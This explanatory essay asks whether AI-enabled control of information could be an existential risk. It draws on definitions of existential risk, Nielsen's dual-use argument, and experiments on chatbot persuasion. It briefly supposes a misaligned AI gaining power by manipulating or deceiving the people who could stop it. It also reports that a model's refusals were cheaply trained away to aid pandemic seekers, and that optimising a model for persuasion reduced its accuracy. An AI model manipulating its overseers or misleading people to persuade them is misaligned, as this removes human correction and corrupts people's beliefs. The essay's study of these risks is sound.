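# Could advanced AI threaten human survival through control of information?

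## What does it mean to say that control of information could threaten human survival?

Information control is systematic power over what people can learn or come to believe. A person, an organisation or an AI system can hold it. Governments have long censored and lied, and few people doubt that this does harm. Some writers now argue that modern technology, especially artificial intelligence, could make this kind of power a danger to humanity as a whole.

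Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford University, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that corruption of the "information ecosystem" multiplies two threats that people already regarded as existential, nuclear weapons and climate change (Lin, 2019). He added that cyber-enabled information warfare had become "an existential threat in its own right", because its growing use could lead to a "global information dystopia" in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic self-government.

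Five months earlier, the Bulletin's experts had left the Clock at two minutes to midnight. *Information wars endanger civilization, say 'Doomsday' experts* (Lanteaume and Sheridan, 2019) reported that the Bulletin counted two existential threats and already saw information warfare as amplifying them. Lin also treated information warfare as a threat in its own right.

Two years later, Lin explained what he meant by information warfare in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Technology and Information Warfare* (Lin, 2021) defines it as giving an audience information that the perpetrator has selected for its potential to influence feelings, beliefs or behaviour to the perpetrator's advantage. The audience may be one person or a whole nation. The "cyber-enabled" kind relies heavily on social media, search engines, AI and similar technologies. The information need not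 be false, and Lin conceded that the activity is not warfare under the laws of war.

Lin also thinks the usual defence against falsehoods fails, according to his testimony. American free-speech law relies on Justice Louis Brandeis's 1927 statement that more speech is the remedy when there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion. Lin doubts that there is still time, because the volume and speed of information have grown until people can process only a small fraction of what is relevant. Under that pressure they fall back on quick, intuitive judgement, and they tend to reject facts that threaten their group's identity. Corrections then come too late, or the people who need them refuse them.

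This is an account of how a society might lose the ability to correct its mistakes. Whether that would be an existential threat depends on the definition of "existential". Researchers who study such risks use the word more narrowly than newspapers do.

### What counts as existential

Researchers usually trace academic work on the subject to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

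He reached the definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect, from a single person through a local group to all of humankind, and by whether the damage is endurable or terminal. For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a country, a recession is endurable, while genocide is terminal for the people it destroys. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

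A "terminal" outcome need not involve death. Bostrom counts life imprisonment as terminal for an individual and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. "Endurable" disasters can be severe, as long as humanity could eventually recover. They include a conventional world war, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, and even a worldwide dark age that ends. This standard is demanding for claims about information, because a regime could deceive everyone on Earth for a generation without causing an existential catastrophe if people could later escape the deception.

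In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) shortened the definition of existential risks to "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He expressly excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth and Ord's to humanity, which could matter if machines outlived people, but the two usually cover the same cases. An existential catastrophe is the event that destroys this potential.

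Ord divides such catastrophes according to what becomes permanent:

- Extinction leaves a world without humans.
- Unrecoverable collapse leaves humans without civilisation. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild and live as foragers for good.
- Unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation standing, in a terrible form that nobody can escape. Ord's example is "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained power over the whole globe and enslaved its people.

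All of these involve lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer reverse. Only extinction is a failure of survival in the strict sense. The foragers are still alive, and so are the subjects of the global regime, who may number in the billions. A writer who calls information control an existential risk may therefore not be predicting any deaths from it, and readers who take "existential" to mean "everyone dies" will misjudge the claim. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, explains that the term is used more widely because analysts worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad without extinction, although some critics think the definition now covers too much.

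Lin's claim is hard to place on this list. An information dystopia sounds closest to Ord's permanent one, but even a worldwide end to democratic self-government would meet the definition only if nobody could ever restore it. In his 2021 testimony, reprinted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021), Lin speaks more narrowly of a threat to "American civilization and democracy", which is local on Bostrom's scales. He also calls climate change an existential threat without qualification, whereas Ord told Fitch that it was unclear how climate change would cause immediate extinction or collapse. Lin seems to be using the word in a different but legitimate sense, as politicians and generals do, for anything that could destroy a country or a way of life.

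In Bostrom's usage, a risk exists wherever the best available estimate gives a bad outcome some probability. Before the first atomic test, for example, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the disaster out with the knowledge of the time. By this standard, it is fairly easy to show that something poses an existential risk, but much harder to show how large the probability is and by what steps the harm would come about.

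### Catastrophic risks and risk factors

A catastrophic risk is less severe than an existential one. The term has no single precise definition, according to the review article *Extinction of the human species*, but here it means a risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could still recover.

An existential risk factor is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond to one, without necessarily being an existential risk itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the idea from Ord.

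Their example is a great-power war, a war between technologically advanced and powerful nations. Even if such a war stayed conventional, killed tens of millions and left humanity able to recover, it would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe while it lasted, because the governments fighting it would have strong reasons to use their nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to fund the development of worse ones. Ord guessed in his conversation with Fitch that perhaps a tenth of all existential risk over the coming century would disappear if great-power war could be ruled out. If the total risk were 10 per cent, to take an invented figure, guaranteed peace among the great powers would lower it to 9 per cent. That reduction of one percentage point would be worth more than eliminating many smaller direct risks.

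The same thing can be both a direct existential risk and a factor that increases other risks. Ord thinks climate change poses a small existential risk directly and a larger one as a risk factor, because a century of disputes over who should do what would leave the world less prepared for other dangers. Lin makes the same two kinds of claim about information, and each needs its own evidence. Someone can reject the idea that information warfare could ruin humanity's future on its own and still think that it makes nuclear war more likely.

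GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb*, a general-audience summary of Lin's article, gives examples of how the multiplying would work. Targeted falsehoods could undermine confidence in the prevention and treatment of disease, or persuade people that climate change is a hoax. They could also make wars more likely, and the summary's example is a hypothetical Cuban Missile Crisis in which Facebook and Twitter existed.

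Bad information acts as a risk factor by making some other danger worse. Ord begins his book with an example from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 was out of radio contact when an American warship dropped small depth charges to force it to the surface. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have started and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented. On the other three submarines in the flotilla, their agreement would have been enough to launch, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. Nobody had deceived Savitsky, but he did not know what was going on, and his ignorance was dangerous because he had a nuclear weapon and two superpowers stood ready to escalate.

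### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and censorship

Information control can work by several means, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, honest or not. A doctor who explains why a drug is necessary and convinces the patient has persuaded him honestly. Philosophers call this rational persuasion, to distinguish it from dishonest persuasion.

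Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Suppose the same doctor makes it plain that she will be upset if the patient refuses the drug, and he takes it to stay on good terms with her, having learned nothing new about it. The case comes from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses it to illustrate the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, or as influence that gets around reason. None of these accounts fits every case. Requiring manipulation to bypass reason altogether would exclude guilt trips and nagging, while counting all non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

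Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, which does not require lying. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, describes an airline ticket advertised for "just $199" by a seller who says nothing false but does not mention fees that bring the total to $299. Deception and manipulation overlap a good deal, since tricking people is one way to get past their judgement, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is manipulating without hiding anything. Someone who sincerely believes a false story and passes it on is not deceiving in this sense, though the listener ends up just as wrong.

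Censorship restricts access to something its author has already made public, because the censor believes it would be bad for people to see it. This is roughly Mathiesen's 2008 definition, which appears in the University of Derby's *The nature of censorship*. A school censors a novel if it removes the book from its library because of what the book contains. Information control includes censorship, but Lin's definition of information warfare does not, because it covers only conveying information.

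Ordinary manipulation changes a few of a person's choices. Philosophers who write about free will also discuss a far more drastic kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation. It reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, for instance by brainwashing or direct interference with the brain. Someone arguing that information control could be catastrophic does not have to assume global manipulation, because slightly influencing the right official, or many voters at once, might be enough. Anyone who does assume it needs much stronger evidence than a study showing that an advertisement works.

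### The proposed routes to catastrophe

A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might gain power by persuading, manipulating or deceiving the people who could otherwise stop it. Humans would then go extinct if its goals left no room for them, or live in a permanent dystopia if it kept them alive with no say over their future. Fitch asked Ord about an AI that has no need to conquer anyone because it can manipulate people in ways they cannot predict. Ord answered by comparing humans to chimpanzees, which are fairly intelligent but live at the mercy of a species with greater mental abilities.

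A ruler might use AI to watch, censor and persuade a population so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove the regime. If that control covered the whole world and outlasted both the ruler and the dynasty, the result would be a permanent dystopia, although humanity would survive in the strict sense.

Epistemic degradation is a decline in a society's ability to find out, check and agree on what is true. It might make other dangers harder to prevent, in which case the outcome is whatever those dangers threaten, which could be extinction in an engineered pandemic or unrecoverable collapse after a nuclear war. Or it might build up alongside other harms until a further shock causes unrecoverable collapse, a pattern known as accumulative risk. No one has to intend either outcome. In Lin's account, technology companies show people material that holds their attention because attention brings in advertising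 money, and this material may push people towards extreme views as a side effect. The AI doesn't have to be especially advanced either. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the systems of 2022 could already add to existential risk through their effects on power and information.

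## Does greater control over reality endanger humanity?

Lin's worry about information belongs to an older and wider one, that people may learn to change the world faster than they learn to protect themselves from the changes. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), and again in *Which Future?* (2026), applies this wider worry to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that would far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. He has little to say about information control. But anyone who expects AI to give someone unprecedented power over beliefs relies on much of the same reasoning, which has four premises:

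1. The better people understand how the world works, the more power they have to change it.
2. That power can destroy as well as help, and people often cannot get the benefit without the danger.
3. Advanced AI will speed up this understanding and put the results within reach of more people.
4. The institutions that protect people from new dangers change slowly and may not keep pace.

If all four hold, someone may get hold of a hugely destructive technology before anyone knows how to defend against it.

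Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, illustrates the first two premises with quantum mechanics, which helped scientists develop semiconductors, new materials and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Biology may follow the same pattern, because researchers working on gene therapy want viruses that can evade the immune system, and that knowledge would also help someone who wanted to start a pandemic. Nielsen concludes that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", meaning that it serves both good and bad ends. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who made a similar point in 1955 when he said that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs".

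This is a rule of thumb, and it leaves open whether good or bad uses will predominate. Nielsen calls that an empirical question about the universe we happen to live in.

People can also misjudge what they have discovered. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two forms of lithium would stay inert. The fallout killed some people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Nielsen is glad that physicists were wrong about the lithium rather than about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

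His main institutional example is fire safety. Societies make buildings, materials and alarms safer rather than trying to design matches that arsonists can't use, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this. Markets provide safety readily when customers can see the harm at once, which is partly why airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. They do much worse with asbestos or air pollution, where the harm is slow or falls on third parties. Damage to public knowledge would probably resemble air pollution, since much of it would fall on people who never bought the product.

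Even so, the four premises establish only that AI could be dangerous. For the danger to be existential, Nielsen's argument also requires a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. Bostrom named this possibility the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nobody knows of such a recipe. Nielsen thinks ASI would very likely find one, but he admits that this is largely intuition and that an acquaintance he respects finds the hypothesis extremely unlikely. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much power is hidden in matter that others, such as economists, lack. Even if he is right, that feeling is weak evidence for a claim about human extinction.

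Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, summarise the argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). They call it "catastrophic tools": AI will speed up the development of harmful technologies and widen access to them. They also list objections, including that people may develop a catastrophic technology without ever using it, and that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. A longer AI Impacts page, *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, adds the objection that AI should also speed up the work of preventing harm. Nielsen answers that defence often requires a whole society to coordinate, which it cannot do at the speed of a computer.

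### An obedient AI could be just as dangerous

Most discussion of AI and extinction concerns a system that escapes human control, which Nielsen regards as one special case. He is most concerned with how much power the machine gives whoever uses it. He points out that an entirely obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it took orders from Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult.

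Nielsen cites the cult as evidence that some people would use such a thing. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian he quotes, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The attacks killed only dozens because the cult was not very good at carrying them out. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence this one lacked.

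AI companies train their models to refuse such requests. But a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars it could retrain a freely available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Armies and companies will also have reasons to build versions with fewer restrictions. Nielsen concludes that sceptics are wrong to dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He also concludes that researchers who make AI more obedient make it easier to sell, which speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities.

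Nielsen may go too far in treating control as secondary. If only a few organisations could build the most capable systems, and those systems reliably refused to help with mass murder, the number of people able to commit it would stay small for a time. Nielsen would reply that the time would be short. Whether it would be depends on how quickly others can copy the technology, which he does not establish in his general argument.

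Greater control over reality could be dangerous even if the people who have it are not murderous. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes the argument, under the heading "human non-alignment", that people who agree about what is good in today's world might choose very different futures if they had far more power. Its example is a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian. With unlimited power, the first might fill the world with efficient machines for producing pleasure, the second might return it to nature, and the third might build magnificent churches. Each might regard the other two futures as a terrible loss. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) reproduces a passage on the same theme, in which moral systems agree about giving to charity but disagree at the extremes.

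One objection is that human values might turn out to be fairly similar, perhaps after long reflection. This is less reassuring when the power is over people's beliefs, because someone who could steer others' reflection could leave nobody to object to a view, whether or not it was right.

Nielsen expects his remedies to require more surveillance, which has played an important part in making fire, aviation and nuclear materials safer. But surveillance gives watchers power over the people they watch, and he warns that a system that relies on trusted authorities is likely to become authoritarian. Fear of one catastrophe could therefore lead people to build systems for controlling information. Nielsen hopes cryptography can help, for instance by letting inspectors check a weapon or a DNA order without learning anything else about it.

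### A discovery that serves attack and defence

When Nielsen gave his talk in January 2026, he saw only very early signs that AI might speed up science and technology. By the end of the year, a striking example had come from cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and to create digital signatures, which could help defend against forgery.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies had already told the US government about them.

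OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding the methods and exact discovery dates of their cryptography findings, and they named no algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reported that neither the companies nor the government had revealed whether the findings merely weaken the affected systems or break them completely. The companies did say that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Those standards rest on different mathematics, and cryptographers designed them to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

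These results are separate from those on lattice cryptography, a basis for some post-quantum systems, that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack in the lattice research would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten today's systems.

The case fits the premise about dual use very well. Knowing where a cipher is weak helps attackers break it and helps defenders decide what to replace. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that scrutiny makes cryptography stronger and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but she is describing how her field has long worked.

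The case offers more hope that institutions can keep pace than Nielsen's argument would suggest. The discoverers warned the government, and a replacement was ready. This was partly luck, because the replacement existed because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat. The next weakness may be in something for which nobody has prepared a substitute. Otto (2026) reported on 2 December, in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, that officials saw no immediate threat but researchers expected the attacks to improve.

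Some of the damage would also be impossible to undo. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A better cipher protects future messages, but not the ones an adversary has already copied.

Johnson found that secrecy also led to increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies had good reason not to publish an attack, but with so few details available, the public could not tell for several days whether the problem was manageable or disastrous.

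### Would the same reasoning condemn electricity?

Another argument on the AI Impacts list, "large impacts", is simpler than Nielsen's. The reasoning is that AI will have very large effects on society, and large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. Grace and Young make the obvious objection that continuing to produce the world's electricity also has enormous effects, compared with stopping, yet nobody considers electricity producers an existential risk for that reason.

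The objection applies to much more than the argument it was aimed at. Electricity came from a deeper understanding of nature. It kills people, powers the laboratories that speed up every other science, and is essential to any modern weapons programme, so it satisfies most of Nielsen's premises too. If those premises were enough to show an existential danger, electricity would be one, and probably so would literacy and universities, which few people would accept. AI Impacts similarly objects elsewhere that the human non-alignment argument applies to anything that empowers people, and that many technologies besides AI speed up technological progress.

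It is also unclear what should count as a single development. *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (AI Impacts, 2021) points out that a development becomes bigger as an analyst groups more things under it. AI looks enormous compared with one new type of battery, but less so compared with modern science as a whole.

Defenders of the argument can reply that AI differs from electricity in speed. Electrification took decades, so engineers and legislators had time to learn from accidents. They might not have that time if AI compressed decades of discovery into a few years. AI Impacts treats this as a separate argument, "loss of control via speed", and compares it to Tetris, where the pieces fall faster and faster until the player can no longer place them well. The AI researcher Richard Ngo guesses that AI will develop more quickly than the industrial revolution did, and that power will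 therefore be more concentrated during the change. Nielsen accepts that societies have usually coped by fixing problems as they arose, as with the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer. He fears that ASI will reveal new threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have found them so far.

They can also appeal to irreversibility, in the sense that some harms would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would do this, whereas a fire from bad wiring leaves survivors who can rewrite the rules. The permanence of knowledge does not distinguish the two cases, since nobody can undiscover electricity either.

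Together these replies answer the objection, but they concede that large effects alone prove very little, and they make the case depend on two claims about AI that might be false. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear whether AI will bring very rapid change, and that AI may also help people make decisions faster. Scientific progress depends on slow experiments and observations as well as on intelligence. Nielsen takes this seriously, though he expects ASI to remove many current bottlenecks before running into new ones.

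### From matter to minds

So far the argument has concerned viruses, bombs and ciphers. To reach information control, it needs one more premise:

5. People or AI systems can learn to understand and steer human minds and societies in the same way.

Nielsen does not defend this premise. He lists "agents of persuasion" in passing among the products that companies will want to make more autonomous. He also warns that brain-computer interfaces might let companies or regulators reshape human thought "in dictatorial ways". AI Impacts goes a little further in its page on catastrophic tools, which lists "human manipulation vectors" alongside powerful weapons and computer attacks as technologies that could pose a risk to humanity, but does not explain what these vectors would be.

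Engineers call a technique reliable if they can predict its result and reproduce it on new material. By this standard, a reliable technique for changing beliefs would move people towards a belief its user had chosen in advance, and would work on people unlike those in the original test. The change would have to affect what people do and last even after they talk with someone who disagrees. Ordinary persuasion falls far short of this standard. An advertiser who wins over two extra customers in every hundred may make a fortune without being able to control what any of them buys.

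People also learn. Someone who has read about a confidence trick is harder to fool with it, whereas lithium behaves as it did in 1954, whatever physicists have published about it since. A technique for steering people may therefore become less effective as they come to recognise it. This protection has limits, because AI systems can learn too and may invent new tricks faster than people can spot them. A weakness common to all human minds, if one exists, could be worse than a weak cipher, because people can't replace their brains the way they can replace a cipher.

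In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) observes that few people change their minds about the big questions about AI risk, and that those with a strong initial view seem to shift only if their friends think differently. This is his impression of one debate, and he attributes the pattern partly to weak evidence on both sides. If people take their opinions from their friends, someone who controlled what their friends appeared to think could influence them without offering any argument, so the pattern does not necessarily show that mass persuasion is hard.

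Rival messages may also limit control. A voter hears from several parties, and if each has an equally capable AI, their efforts may partly cancel out. Full control would then depend less on persuasive technique than on keeping competitors from reaching the audience. A government that can censor is much better placed to do this than a company that can only advertise.

A weaker version of the premise is easier to believe. Brewers made good beer for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was, and a company can likewise learn by trial and error which messages persuade people, without having a theory of the mind. But the weaker version also makes the comparison with electricity relevant again. Printing and radio made persuasion cheaper too, and a false belief, unlike the death of a population, can be reversed later. To establish that AI is different, someone would have to show that it changes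 minds more effectively than older methods, or that it lets the persuader permanently prevent correction.

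## How much can AI change what people believe and do?

Researchers use randomised experiments to test how well AI changes people's minds and whether it also changes what they do. They randomly assign some participants to talk to a chatbot that argues for a position and others to a control group, whose members chat about something harmless or watch an unrelated video. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike at the start, so a clear difference in their opinions afterwards probably comes from the conversation.

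Some researchers compare the share of people in each group who support a policy. If 40 of every 100 people in the control group support it, and 50 of every 100 in the chatbot group, the difference is 10 percentage points. Other researchers ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and compare the two groups' averages. A 10-point effect on that scale could come from everyone agreeing a little more, rather than from one person in ten switching sides, so results in the two units are not directly comparable. Researchers usually add a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true effect about 95 times in 100. If the interval includes zero, the conversation may have had no effect.

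### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 19 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. People could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The reported total of 76,977 participants counts people again if they joined more than one experiment, but according to the methods section, 42,357 different people took part.

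The leading models moved opinions by about 10 points compared with the control group. Conversation itself seems to help. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points with a 200-word written message and by 2.9 points more when it could talk with them.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra persuasion (points) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 | 95% interval 1.07 to 2.13 |
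| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | p < 0.001 |
| A "reward model" that picks the replies of freely available models | 2.32 | p < 0.001 |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 | 95% interval 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 95% interval 0.22 to 0.64 |

A p-value below 0.001 means that if the change had no effect, fewer than one in a thousand experiments would show a gain at least this large.

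The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Larger models are therefore probably not the main way AI will become more persuasive.

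Hackenburg and colleagues used a form of post-training aimed directly at persuasion. They trained a copy of GPT-4o, called the reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A few large companies may therefore not be able to keep persuasive AI to themselves. That would reduce the risk of a monopoly, but it would also make those companies' safeguards less likely to be enough.

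Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasion by up to 51 per cent and that prompting, meaning the instructions given to the model, raised it by 27 per cent. These percentages are relative. Instructing the model to use facts raised the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, a gain of 27 per cent but a little over two points on the scale. The University of Oxford's summary for general readers, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, attributes the gain of up to 51 per cent to both supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling. But supervised fine-tuning, which here meant training models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations, made no detectable difference to persuasion in the experiment.

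Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people have worried about "microtargeting" since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in later experiments also facts such as age, education and party. No version added as much as one point. But a chatbot could learn much more than this from years of private conversations, and the experiments don't show how much that deeper knowledge would add.

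To estimate what someone could achieve by using every method at once, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. In those conversations, opinions moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement.

### Advertisements and expert humans

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much people already persuade one another. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 people. Some participants considered whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that American states charge their own residents. They were randomly assigned to watch a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing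 in favour, chat with one of four AI models that argued the same, or watch an unrelated video.

The chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points (standard error 0.9) and the advertisement raised it by 13.5 (standard error 1.3). A standard error is the typical amount an estimate would vary between samples, and a 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference of nearly seven points is too large to attribute to chance.

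This was the study's only direct comparison with an advertisement. The researchers had planned another on the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so they used a figure from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. The resulting comparison was 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the advertisement. In November 2025 they tested newer models on 6,157 people, without an advertisement group. Average effects ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 (standard error 3.0) to 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard error 5.1).

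Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are more persuasive than standard advertisements, and per person they probably are. But the chatbot in the first experiment typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, while the video lasted no more than a minute, so some of the advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer. An advertiser can also show a short video to millions of people who would never agree to a long argument with a chatbot.

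*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and participants did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. The AI moved opinions by almost 14 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and it was more persuasive than each group of humans.

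| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues seven days in advance | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

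The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders in every group except the random online workers could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters returned to spend about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

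The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a short time, and there is little sign of special insight into the human mind.

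The result may not generalise to face-to-face conversation, which is how canvassers normally work. In the experiment, people waited a minute and a half for the canvassers to type a reply, and the canvassers couldn't paste in prepared text. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and rate each one's accuracy after a web search. On a sample of claims, these ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Models and instructions that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

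About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate overall, but accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. This version was also much more persuasive than its predecessor, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the 500 conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

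The evidence suggests that the models don't persuade people by lying to them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models' errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, some of which are wrong. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is also not inevitable, since supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost five percentage points without measurably reducing persuasion.

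Even as a by-product, inaccuracy can do damage if nobody notices it. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims left people feeling just as well informed as accurate ones did. People could not check the claims themselves, at least not during a fast conversation, so accuracy depends largely on whoever builds and runs the system. The same is true when AI corrects false beliefs.

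The evidence is mixed on how generally facts make AI more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instructions and found no overall benefit. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, such as by calling a representative, but not in those where it cited sources and numbers. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the chatbot may have urged action mainly on people who were already changing their minds.

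### From opinions to actions

People often say they support something and then do nothing about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) describes two experiments that tested whether AI can get people to act, using 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked with an AI model about either a real petition or a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign the petition, participants then had to go to a separate page and enter their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who finished.

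Conversations about a petition raised the share of people who signed it by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second (p < 0.001 in both). The petitions covered issues such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. In the first experiment, people also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. The effect on a tedious clicking task that raised money for the organisation was weaker, and it disappeared when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

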